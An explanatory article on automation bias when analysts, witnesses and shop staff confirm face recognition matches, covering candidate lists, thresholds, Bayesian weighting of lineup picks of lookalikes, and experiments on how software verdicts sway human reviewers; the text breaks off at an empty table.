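# Automation bias when witnesses, shop staff and police officers confirm face recognition matches

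## How a face search ends in a human decision

Face recognition software measures how similar two images of faces are. Police use it to identify unknown people, such as a thief recorded by a shop's security camera, and some shops use it to spot people they have banned. The software only proposes a match, and a person then decides whether it is right. That person may be a police analyst, a detective, a cashier or a witness to the crime.

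Governments rely heavily on a person making the final decision. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament quotes Britain's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which says face recognition "should always involve human intervention" before a decision is made against anyone. The Australian government has adopted a similar rule. The protection these rules give depends on how often people catch the software's errors rather than repeat them.

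### From probe image to candidate list

A face recognition search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software compares it with a gallery, a database of known faces such as mugshots or driving licence photos. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the steps. A detector finds the face in the picture, then crops and resizes it. A neural network turns the cropped face into a template, which is a list of numbers. A comparator measures how close two templates are and produces a single number, the similarity score. In the usual design, the software compares the probe with every face in the gallery and then sorts the results by score.

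Most algorithms first shrink the face, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A person with a sharp photograph may therefore notice a mole or scar that the software never used, and a mark that appears in only one of the photos can rule a candidate out. This is a good reason to have a person look, though a weaker one when the probe is a blurred still from a camera above a shop door.

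The operator then decides how much of the sorted list to keep. The operator can set a threshold, a similarity score above which the software reports a match, or ask for a fixed number of the most similar candidates, however low their scores. *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards institute NIST (Grother, 2026), gives the example of a search whose eight best candidates score between 0.016 and 3.142. A reviewer would see all eight without a threshold, but only one with a threshold of 3.0.

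Criminal investigators usually work without a threshold, according to the National Academies, and this has some merit. In a NIST test, nearly every algorithm failed on one heavily blurred portrait, but two ranked the right man 16th and 42nd in a gallery of 12 million. With either of those two, an investigator reviewing the top 50 candidates would have had the right man on the list, but would also have had to reject by eye the 15 or 41 strangers ranked above him.

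A list without a threshold also cannot come back empty, because sorting always puts somebody at the top. If the gallery holds no photo of the culprit, the top places go to the innocent people who look most like him. The National Academies put the software's false positive rate in this setting at 100 percent, because every search for an absent person returns candidates. Any reviewer who accepts one of them has made a false match, a match between images of two different people. A bigger gallery supplies closer lookalikes, but the similarity increases slowly, much as the tallest of 10,000 people is only a little taller than the tallest of 1,000. Relatives are the exception. When testers placed a photo of one woman among 12 million unrelated faces and searched with a photo of her sister, every algorithm ranked the woman first.

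Setting a threshold reduces false matches but also makes the software miss some people who are in the gallery. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, no search for an absent person returned anybody, but the success rate for people who were in the gallery dropped to 91.9 percent. At 0.8, false matches occurred at very different rates across groups. Among searches for people absent from the gallery, 0.04 percent returned a candidate for white people, compared with 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. The test used mostly good photographs, so a force that searches with poor ones may need a different threshold.

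### What a "93 percent match" means

Each developer invents its own scale for similarity scores, and no standard governs what the numbers mean. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 2 to 3, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 19,000. The National Academies reject reading a score of 93 on a scale from 0 to 100 as a 93 percent chance that the software has found the right person. Grother lists the scores that four algorithms gave to photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms gave scores of 6803.72 and 0.4118, both strong matches, while two algorithms from 2014 gave 2521 and 0.562, both failures.

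A detective needs to know how likely it is that the candidate is the person in the probe image, and the score would not give that probability even if everybody understood its scale. Testers can work out how often photographs of two different people reach a given score, which is the false match rate. The probability that the detective needs also depends on how many strangers the software searched and how likely that person was to be in the gallery. Even a correct match does not establish guilt, since the man on the video may be a customer who walked past the shelf ten minutes before the theft.

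Operators treat high scores as proof of identity, and the National Academies warn that this can bias the person who reviews the images.

### From lead to warrant

An analyst compares each photo on the candidate list with the probe and either rejects them all or picks one and sends that person's name to an investigator as a lead. In Britain, according to the National Physical Laboratory, more than one officer typically judges the candidates, for instance the officer who ran the search and the one investigating the case.

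A lead is supposed to give the investigator someone to look into. The obvious next step is to look for independent corroboration, meaning evidence that links the suspect to the crime and does not derive from his resemblance to the culprit, such as a fingerprint, phone records or the stolen goods. But the investigator may instead compare the candidate's licence photo with the video himself, send a single photo to a witness and ask whether this is the man, or arrange a photo array. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) describes the array as the most common identification procedure in the United States. It consists of six portraits, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses will often pick a filler, and the police will then know that the witness is mistaken. A single photo has no fillers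 to expose a guess, and the guide notes that police typically keep it for witnesses who already know the person.

If a person confirms the match, the investigator can ask a judge for an arrest warrant, which in the United States requires probable cause. Garvie (2023), writing for defence lawyers, argues that a face recognition match is often an investigative lead "only on paper" and that in many cases it has been the main or only evidence of identity. *A Forensic Without the Science*, a report from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school, likewise finds that police have used matches as probable cause despite assurances that they would not.

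The people who confirm a match along this chain do two different tasks. Face matching means judging whether two images in view show the same person, and it involves no memory. Eyewitness identification means picking out, from memory, a person seen during an event.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* that trained examiners learn to distrust their overall impression of a face and to compare it feature by feature. An untrained officer matches faces with only ordinary eyesight, and perhaps with a supervisor waiting for the result. An eyewitness relies on memory, often of a stranger they saw briefly.

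A store employee who was not there and has only watched the video is hard to classify. The employee is matching faces if given a still from the video, and otherwise is relying on memory of a recording that the detective could also watch. *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (Kovera, 2023) recounts that the "witness" who picked Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, from a photo array was a security contractor who had only watched the video. The task would be easier for an employee who already knew the suspect from earlier visits, because people are much better at recognizing faces they know.

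### How hard it is to match an unfamiliar face

Kovera, a psychologist who wrote her report for Williams's lawsuit, says people match familiar faces correctly about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy can fall to chance when the faces are unfamiliar. Most people do not expect this, presumably because they recognise friends and colleagues every day and seldom find out when they have mistaken one stranger for another.

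Her main illustration is a 2008 experiment by Megreya and Burton. Participants looked at a live person for 30 seconds and then tried to pick him out of ten photographs from memory. When the photographs did not include him, 20.5 percent picked somebody. In the matching version, he stayed in view while participants looked through the photographs, which removed memory from the task but did not make it easier. When his photo was missing, 37.8 percent picked someone. When it was there, 66.9 percent chose it and 15 percent chose another man.

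The experiment used no software. It used a live person and ten photographs, so its percentages are not error rates for police work, where one or both images may be dark or blurred. Kovera cites research in which poor lighting and low image quality made matching even harder. The experiment does establish that a human check on face recognition starts with a substantial error rate, before anyone has told the reviewer anything.

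Researchers separate two reasons for such errors. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Response bias, written c, is the person's leaning towards one answer or the other. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that a reviewer calls "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that the same reviewer also calls "same". Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

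c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations. The z of 50 percent is 0, that of 84 percent is about 1 and that of 16 percent about −1. A positive c means a leaning towards "different", a negative c a leaning towards "same".

Suppose three invented reviewers each judge 100 pairs of photos that show the same person and 100 that show two people.

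| Reviewer | Says "same" to same-person pairs | Says "same" to different-person pairs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ben and Carla accept the same number of false matches, but for different reasons. Ben can tell faces apart as well as Anna can, but he is readier to say "same". Carla has no such leaning but is worse at telling faces apart. A study that reported only the 31 errors would not show this difference. Better photographs or training might help Carla. Ben needs a reason to be more cautious, or needs somebody to remove whatever is pushing him towards "same".

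Edakoth and colleagues showed face pairs to 801 untrained volunteers without giving them any verdict from the software. The volunteers said "same" to 67 percent of the pairs that showed one person and to 21 percent of the different-person pairs that the software had scored as most alike. These rates give a d′ of 1.24 and a c of 0.18, so the volunteers leaned slightly towards "different". That may be because nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed two different people.

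### Automation bias and the two routes to error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information conflicts with it. Researchers first studied it mostly in aircraft cockpits, and later in other places where people supervise machines, such as power station control rooms. They distinguish errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In one study, every pilot who got a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, though the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. In a simulation with experienced air traffic controllers, a device that flagged aircraft on conflicting courses failed near the end, and far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when working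 without the device.

An officer makes an error of commission by accepting a false match because the software returned it, and an error of omission by passing over the real culprit because the software ranked him 42nd. Adding a colleague may not help much either, since the presence of a second crew member did not affect automation bias in another cockpit study. Whether this also holds for two officers who judge a face one after the other probably depends on whether the second officer knows what the first one decided.

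Automation bias is easy to confuse with two other biases. Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. A detective who settled on a suspect because of a neighbour's tip, and who now sees the suspect's chin in every frame of the video, shows confirmation bias even though no machine was involved. Bias from case information arises when facts about the case influence a judgement that should rest on the images alone, for instance when an analyst learns that a candidate has three convictions for theft. All three biases can affect the same person, but they need different remedies. Hiding the similarity score from an analyst, for example, does not stop knowledge of the convictions from influencing the analyst's judgement.

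Automation bias occurs only when a person believes that a machine has given an answer. The first way a human check can repeat the software's error is therefore that the reviewer or witness learns what the software found. They may see a score on a screen or a face at the top of a list, or a detective may mention on the phone that the system got a hit. In the table, one would expect this to turn Anna into Ben.

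The other route doesn't depend on trust in machines, and it can mislead a witness who has never heard of face recognition. The software has searched perhaps millions of people for the face most like the culprit's, so if it returns an innocent man, he looks remarkably like the culprit. The police then show his photo to a witness. If his is the only photo, the witness has nobody to compare him with. If he is in a photo array, the fillers were usually chosen by some other method. The National Academies guide recommends fillers who fit the witness's description, but a description such as "thirties, heavy build, short beard" fits a great many men, while the software chose the suspect because he closely resembles the culprit's actual face. The witness picks the best likeness, who is the innocent man the software returned. This is closer to Carla's trouble than to Ben's, because the choice itself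 has become harder to get right.

Kovera finds both routes in the Williams case, where the contractor knew that face recognition had produced a suspect and the fillers came from a detective's collection of saved photos. A police force could prevent the first by not telling witnesses about the search, but the second would remain as long as the software chose the suspect and the fillers were chosen some other way.

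## Why a witness's agreement with the software proves less than it seems

Suppose a detective keeps the witness from learning about the face recognition search and shows a proper photo array, and the witness picks the software's candidate. The witness's choice adds little to the software's if both relied on the same poor information, just as a second doctor's opinion adds little if both doctors looked at the same blurred X-ray.

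Agreement between two sources strengthens a case only to the extent that their errors are independent, meaning that when one is wrong, the other is no more likely than usual to make the same mistake. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, an American whose fingerprint investigators wrongly matched to a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. People with similar fingerprints need not look alike, so a witness who had seen the bomber would have had no particular reason to pick Mayfield's photo. If a witness had picked it, the police would have had a second, separate reason to suspect him.

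Face recognition software returns a man because his face resembles the culprit's in the probe image. Witnesses go by resemblance too. Kovera explains that they compare each photo in an array with their memory of the culprit and tend to pick the closest one, provided it is close enough to satisfy them. The resemblance that led the software to return an innocent man is therefore likely to mislead the witness as well.

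Police have also run into this problem without software, whenever they found a suspect by his looks. Fitzgerald recounts how one crime victim pointed out Thomas Haynesworth, an innocent man, on the street, and four other victims then picked him from police lineups. Kovera reports that several witnesses had identified the same innocent person in 32 percent of the mistaken identification cases recorded by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

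### What a pick does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a witness's pick is worth. Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, describe the task of judging a witness's choice as "a natural Bayesian problem". In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of guilt after the pick = odds of guilt before the pick × P(pick if guilty) / P(pick if innocent)

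where P stands for probability. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one.

In this illustrative example, the candidate has a 20 percent chance of being guilty before the witness sees the array, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50 percent of the time and an innocent one 5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of 10. A pick therefore multiplies the odds by 10, to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71 percent.

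Now suppose that the candidate, if innocent, is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 30 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 50/30, or about 1.67, and a pick raises the odds only to 0.42, a probability of about 29 percent. The pick adds 9 percentage points in this version and 51 in the first, though the witness may have behaved the same way in both. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions*, an article on measuring witness accuracy, points out that this gain depends on how well witnesses can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Telling them apart is harder when the innocent suspect is a lookalike.

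*Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* (Shen, Colloff and colleagues, 2022) gives 5 percent as the typical rate for an ordinary innocent suspect. But in the main experiment it analyses, the researchers chose a man who only moderately resembled the culprit to play the innocent suspect. A face search would have returned the man who most resembled the culprit.

Adding witnesses helps much less when the suspect is a lookalike. *Too good to be true* (2016), a probability analysis of seemingly overwhelming evidence, begins with a trial in which witness after witness accuses the same defendant. If three witnesses independently pick the candidate from the example above, and each would pick an innocent suspect 5 percent of the time, their picks multiply the odds of guilt by 1,000 and the chance of guilt passes 99 percent. If each would pick an innocent lookalike 30 percent of the time, the three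 picks together multiply the odds by about 4.6, less than a single pick does in the first case, and the chance of guilt reaches only 54 percent.

### What other evidence contributes

The result also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely the candidate was to be guilty before the witness saw him. The table repeats the calculation for other prior probabilities, still assuming that witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time.

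| Chance of guilt before the pick | After a pick, if witnesses choose an innocent suspect 5% of the time | After a pick, if witnesses choose an innocent lookalike 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 34% | 8% |
| 20% | 71% | 29% |
| 50% | 91% | 63% |
| 80% | 98% | 87% |

*Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, an article on police lineups, describes a hypothetical precinct where the suspect is almost never guilty. Even a confident pick there deserves scepticism, while an uncertain pick is strong evidence in a precinct where suspects are almost always guilty. A chart in the article sets the threshold for probable cause at 51 percent, although American courts have never fixed a number. At that threshold, a pick of the lookalike would justify an arrest only if his chance of guilt before the pick was at least about 38 percent, compared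 with 9 percent for an ordinary suspect.

Psychologists therefore recommend evidence-based suspicion, which means that the police should have specific evidence against a suspect before they show his photo to any witness. Kovera notes that an expert panel included this in its 2020 recommendations, which the American Psychology-Law Society adopted as its policy. Suppose phone records place the candidate's phone outside the shop at the time of the theft, and that such a record is ten times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones. The phone evidence alone raises his chance of guilt from 20 to 71 percent. A witness's pick then raises it to 81 percent, even assuming that he would look like the thief if he were innocent. The detective can count the phone record in full because an innocent man's resemblance to the thief has no effect on where his phone was.

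Whether the police get the phone records before or after the array matters a good deal in practice, even though the order in which the numbers are multiplied doesn't change the result. If the police get the records first and find that the candidate's phone was in another town, they can drop him without risking a mistaken identification. If a witness has already picked him, a detective may instead look for reasons why the phone was somewhere else.

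Police rarely know the prior probability. According to Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, the only estimate from real police work comes from lineups that Houston police showed to 348 witnesses. A statistical model of the witnesses' answers suggests that 35 percent of those lineups contained the culprit. Wixted and Mickes also applied the model to a laboratory study in which they knew the true share, and its estimate was close.

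A face search could give a prior well above or well below that. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software almost always ranked the right person first when the photographs were good and he was in the gallery. So searching a sharp probe image against a gallery that covers most adults might yield a candidate with an 80 percent chance of guilt. A witness's pick would then raise that chance to 87 percent, and nearly all of the case against him would still come from the search. If the probe image is dark and the gallery may not include the culprit, the prior could be a few percent.

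The detective may not notice the difference. Kovera reports that police officers often overestimate a suspect's chance of guilt when they have little evidence against him. She adds that a Black candidate is less likely to be the culprit to begin with, because the software produces more false matches for Black faces. A study she co-wrote concludes that the amount of evidence police gather before an identification probably explains more of the racial disparity in wrongful convictions than witnesses' difficulty recognizing faces of another race does.

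### Why fillers do not expose a lookalike

*Some background on Lineup Fairness*, from the University of Texas at El Paso, shows how much fillers protect an innocent suspect. If witnesses feel they must pick someone from a fair lineup, an innocent suspect's risk of being picked is one divided by the number of people in it, or about 17 percent for six people. If only he and one other person fit the witness's description, the risk rises to 50 percent.

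An array can pass this test and still fail to protect the software's candidate, because nobody chose the fillers by searching for men who look like the culprit. A simple model shows how much more closely the candidate can resemble the culprit than they do. Suppose that resemblance to the culprit follows a bell curve, as men's height does. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the closest match in a group of randomly chosen men should be, for groups of different sizes. The last column gives the equivalent height of the tallest man in each group, for a population with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm.

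| Men chosen at random | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected height of the tallest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 183 cm |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 198 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 209 cm |
| 49,000,000 | 5.6 | 214 cm |

A search of a million faces can find an innocent person who looks much more like the culprit than five fillers chosen only because they fit a description. It is like searching a million men for one as tall as a giant, finding a man of 209 cm, and putting him in a lineup with five men picked at random. A witness who remembers a giant will easily pick him, whether or not he is the culprit.

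The gallery size in the last row of the table, about 49 million photographs, is that of the Williams case, according to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that mainly the people in the culprit's demographic group affect the result, since adding women hardly changes a search for a man. But even if only one photo in fifty was of a comparable man, the software still had about a million to choose from.

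Shen and colleagues report that many police departments instead choose fillers who look like the suspect. This is unlikely to solve the problem when the software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. Fillers chosen for resembling the suspect tend to look less like the culprit than the suspect does, so the suspect is still likely to be the closest match. They also analyse an experiment with about 10,000 participants, in which fillers very similar to the suspect made witnesses miss more culprits without measurably protecting innocent suspects.

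*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) measured the effect of selection in real searches. It compared the highest score that each probe image reached against any stranger in a gallery with the scores of ordinary pairs of strangers. The highest scores clustered well above the ordinary ones.

Argueta and colleagues then tested what happens when the top-ranked stranger is put in a photo array. They searched three galleries of police mugshots for the faces of eight men, leaving out the men's own photos. The closest stranger's similarity score averaged 0.18 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. Students who had studied the real man's face then looked for him in arrays of six photos. They picked the stranger from the smallest gallery 8.2 percent of the time and the stranger from the largest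 20.2 percent of the time. In the arrays with strangers from the largest gallery, students picked someone 62.5 percent of the time, so each of the six photos would have received about 10 percent of the answers if none had stood out.

When the real culprit was there, the students picked him 54.9 percent of the time. With a prior of 20 percent, Bayes' rule turns these rates into a 63 percent chance of guilt after a pick with the smallest gallery and a 40 percent chance with the largest. So the 30 percent in the worked example is higher than anything the experiment found, but the experiment used far smaller galleries than the police search. Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger at that scale. The bell curve model also predicts a stronger effect, but with each further increase in gallery size mattering less. In the experiment, the similarity scores rose faster at the end than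 the model predicts. This may be chance, since there were so few culprits, or it may be related to the largest gallery coming from a later edition of the mugshot collection.

### How much the errors really overlap

A witness's pick can add evidence to a software match mainly because people and software judge faces differently. Argueta and colleagues noticed that their participants often relied on hairstyle and sometimes rejected a genuine photo of a man because he had cut off his braids. The software they used is designed to rely on stable features of the face. It may therefore match a stranger whose bone structure resembles the culprit's, while a witness rejects him because his hair is different. The observation about hairstyle was informal, so it does not show how often witnesses avoid the software's error this way.

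The bell curve model can give a rough idea of how far the software's measure of resemblance must differ from a person's before a filler usually looks more like the culprit to a witness. Suppose the correlation between the two measures is 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best of a million faces, at 4.9 standard deviations on the software's scale, would then average about 2.4 on the human scale, which is still twice the 1.2 of the best of five random fillers. The correlation would have to fall below about 0.24 before one of the fillers usually looked more like the culprit.

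An analyst who picks from the candidate list may also increase the overlap. Argueta and colleagues report that in the Williams case the software returned 243 candidates, and the examiner at the Michigan State Police chose Williams, who ranked ninth, over eight candidates with higher scores. So a person had chosen his face before any witness saw it. A careful analyst also removes some lookalikes, but those who remain are likely to fool people as well as the software.

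The value of a witness's agreement also depends on what the witness saw. The software's only information about the culprit is the probe image. If a camera above a shop door produced a dark, blurred still, the candidate may look more like the blurred image than like the thief, and a cashier who stood across the counter from the thief could notice that. An employee who only watched the video saw him from the same angle as the camera, in the same poor light and with the same detail missing, so her agreement is worth less than the cashier's.

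A witness who was there may also remember the thief's build, voice or gait, none of which the software used. But a photo array shows only faces, so these memories help only if the police compare the witness's description with the candidate in person. Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim picked her photo. The victim's description was better evidence about her than his choice of photo, because she was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime and, as Argueta and colleagues note, he had not mentioned a pregnancy.

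The best case for trusting a pick rests on the witness's confidence. Wixted and Mickes show that in a laboratory study with 6,230 participants, picks made with high confidence were correct about 97 percent of the time when half the lineups contained the culprit. Their model of the Houston data gives a similar figure. If this held for face search candidates, a confident pick would be strong evidence even if the candidate was unlikely to be the culprit beforehand. But the laboratory study had no designated innocent suspect, so they counted one sixth of the wrong picks from lineups without the culprit as picks of an innocent suspect. This assumes that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. They found no sign that this assumption was wrong for Houston, but they name a suspect's resemblance to a publicised photo as one thing that could make it wrong.

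They also describe a version of their model in which the innocent suspect stands out, which can be used to calculate how strongly a confident pick of a lookalike points to guilt. In the model, each face gives the witness a memory signal, a number for how well it matches the remembered culprit. The signals vary with a standard deviation of 1. Fillers average 0, the culprit averages 2.5, and the witness makes a confident pick if the strongest signal exceeds 2.77. The two researchers chose these values for a simulation, so the result is only an illustration. About 39 percent of culprits exceed 2.77, compared with 0.28 percent of innocent suspects who are like any other filler, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 140. If the innocent suspect averages 1.0 instead, 3.8 percent exceed it, and the ratio falls to about 10. With a prior of 20 percent, a confident pick raises the probability of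 guilt to 97 percent for the ordinary suspect and 72 percent for the lookalike. A confident pick of a lookalike is therefore still evidence of guilt, but much weaker evidence than the Houston figures would suggest.

A witness's failure to pick the candidate is also evidence. In the worked example, a witness fails to pick a guilty candidate 50 percent of the time and an innocent lookalike 70 percent of the time, so the chance of guilt falls from 20 to about 15 percent. If the witness could pick the culprit 80 percent of the time, it would fall to about 7 percent. A detective who counts every pick as confirmation and blames every failure on bad memory ignores this evidence. Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes a St. Louis case in which a security guard first chose another man's photo and picked the software's candidate, Christopher Gatlin, only after a detective prompted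 him to look again.

### How a warrant counts one resemblance twice

An officer who wants an arrest warrant lists the evidence in a sworn statement. It might say that a face recognition search returned the suspect's licence photo, that the officer compared the photo with the video and saw the same man, and that a witness picked him from a photo array. The judge sees three pieces of evidence from three sources. But if the suspect is an innocent man who looks like the culprit, that resemblance alone could have produced all three.

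The mistake is easy to state in terms of probability. For an innocent suspect,

P(match and pick) = P(match) × P(pick, given the match)

When weighing the witness's identification, the judge should use the chance that a witness picks an innocent man whom the software has already selected for his resemblance to the culprit, which is 30 percent in the worked example. Listing the software match and the identification separately can lead the judge to use 5 percent instead, the chance for an innocent man about whom nothing else is known. Starting from the 20 percent prior, which already includes the evidence of the match, the judge would then put the probability that the man is the culprit at 71 percent, when it should be 29 percent.

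Inquest argues that suggestive identification procedures can "launder" bad face recognition results, because the case against the suspect then appears to rest on a human witness. The arithmetic shows that a well-run procedure can do this too. Inquest also quotes Gary Wells, a leading eyewitness researcher, as saying that a match paired with an eyewitness identification should not be the basis for a criminal charge. Fitzgerald summarises draft guidance from a working group on face comparison, which likewise tells police not to rely on an eyewitness identification alone to corroborate a lead.

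A witness's pick does add something when the image is clear and the witness is confident and saw the culprit up close, so Wells's rule may sound too strict for such a case. But the statement must still disclose that a face search produced the suspect, because the judge needs to know that to decide how much the pick adds. The judge can then ask how often each item of evidence would turn up against an innocent man who happened to look like the culprit. Such a man would often look right to an officer comparing photographs, and a witness would pick him more often than most innocent men, but he would seldom have the stolen goods in his flat.

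## Experiments in which people see the software's verdict on a pair of faces

An officer who compares a candidate's photo with the probe image usually knows that the software has already matched the two. Since at least 2018, psychologists have measured how this knowledge affects people's answers, mostly with passport checks in mind rather than police work.

In the usual experiment, volunteers look at photographs of two unfamiliar faces and decide whether they show the same person. A label gives the software's verdict, "same" or "different", and some of the labels are wrong. For comparison, the same volunteers or a second group judge pairs without a verdict. The task is face matching, so the results are relevant to analysts, officers and shop staff who compare images, but hardly to eyewitnesses.

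Researchers can measure how far people repeat the software's errors by comparing their answers on wrongly labelled pairs with their answers on unlabelled ones. To find out whether a human check improves the result, they can compare the accuracy of people who see the labels with that of the software alone. A volunteer who copied every label would be exactly as accurate as the software, so reviewers improve accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

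### What a wrong label does

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments with 30 students in each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed two different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at passport control. In the first two experiments, the label shown with each pair was right for 60 percent of the pairs, wrong for 20 percent and "unresolved" for the rest, so a quarter of the labels that gave a verdict were wrong.

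In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. The students judged 81 percent of same-person pairs correctly when the label was right and 72 percent when it was wrong. For different-person pairs, the figures were 69 and 61 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers told the students that most labels were right and that they should check each pair carefully. A wrong label lowered accuracy from 85 to 66 percent on same-person pairs and from 70 to 48 percent on different-person pairs.

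The third experiment first built up the students' trust in the labels. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and for half of those pairs the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the final 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair in that final block. Across both kinds of pair, students did significantly worse on wrong labels in the third experiment than in the first. The second experiment did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether checking a label is riskier than trying to ignore it.

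Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. The researchers labelled every pair "same" for half of the people who saw labels and "different" for the other half, so half of all labels were wrong. A control group saw no labels. The paper's rates imply that volunteers judged about 77.5 percent of pairs correctly when the label was right, 70.5 percent when it was wrong and 75 percent when there was no label.

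For the police, the most serious error is accepting a false match. The table shows how often volunteers judged the faces of two different people to be the same person.

| Experiment | No verdict | Label "different" (right) | Label "same" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 37% | 31% | 39% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check each pair | 31% | 30% | 52% |
| Howard and colleagues | 19% | 17% | 25% |

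People accepted many false matches even without a label, and a wrong label consistently raised that rate, by between 2 and 21 percentage points. The 21-point increase comes from 30 students who each saw three wrongly labelled pairs, while the 6-point increase in the last row comes from a much larger sample. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

### Why the label changes the answer

Howard and colleagues found that labels changed how ready people were to say "same". Response bias (c) was 0.16 without labels, 0.05 for pairs labelled "same" and 0.27 for pairs labelled "different". A "same" label would move Anna, one of the invented reviewers from the first section, only about a fifth of the way towards Ben. The study found no clear sign that labels also made people worse at telling faces apart, as they might if they drew attention away from the faces. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.39 without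 labels, 1.24 for pairs labelled "same" and 1.38 for pairs labelled "different", with overlapping margins of error.

The paper describes the difference between the two labels as a full step on the answer scale, for example from "I am not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match. This description applies to answers near the middle of the scale. The answers moved by an average of 0.39 of a step over all pairs.

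Telling some of the volunteers that the labels came from a human reviewer instead of a computer made no measurable difference. The false acceptance rate was 8.7 percentage points higher after "same" than after "different" when the labels were attributed to a computer, and 8.3 points higher when they were attributed to a human. Yet 18 percent of those asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify a person, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers. The groups were too small to rule out a slight difference in influence, but the result suggests that much of what looks like automation bias in these experiments is deference to any earlier answer. An officer who hears that a colleague found the match may be swayed about as much as one who hears that the software did.

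The change in leaning also makes a reviewer's "yes" weaker evidence of a match. In the Maryland experiment, people who saw no label accepted 70 percent of same-person pairs and 19 percent of different-person pairs, a likelihood ratio of 3.7. People who saw a "same" label accepted 72 and 25 percent, a ratio of 2.9. If a candidate has a 20 percent chance of being the person in the probe image, a "yes" raises that chance to 48 percent when the reviewer saw no label and to 42 percent when the reviewer saw a "same" label. With the rates from the second Kent experiment, the chances rise to 37 and 29 percent.

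These ratios are more useful than overall accuracy for judging police practice, because accuracy depends on how many wrong labels the researchers included. When a police search has no threshold and the culprit is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong. No experiment described here had nearly so high a share of wrong labels. People might become more suspicious if they noticed so many errors, but an officer seldom finds out which candidates were wrong.

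### Right verdicts that people overrule

Both of these early studies used invented labels, which were wrong far more often than good software is on clear photographs. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes five experiments that used labels based on a real neural network. The participants were British volunteers, about 40 to 50 in each group. Each volunteer judged 84 pairs alone and another 84 with the computer's answer shown below the question. The network had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs closest to the network's threshold.

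In the first experiment the simulated software was right on 97.6 percent of the pairs, and the volunteers knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 percent alone to 83.5 percent with the software, while a control group stayed at about 75 percent. But they could have scored 97.6 percent by copying every verdict. They got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong and the software only two, so even if they accepted both software errors, they must have overruled about 12 correct verdicts.

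They did not make up for this by catching the software's errors. On different-person pairs that the software wrongly labelled "same", their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points from the unaided level, compared with 3 points in the control group. Only two pairs in the experiment had this kind of error, so the figure is rough.

Two later studies used simulated software of the same kind. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face*, tested 160 Americans. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 Americans each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in all three studies. The unaided figures for the 2025 study are calculated from averages in the paper.

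| Experiment | Software alone | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
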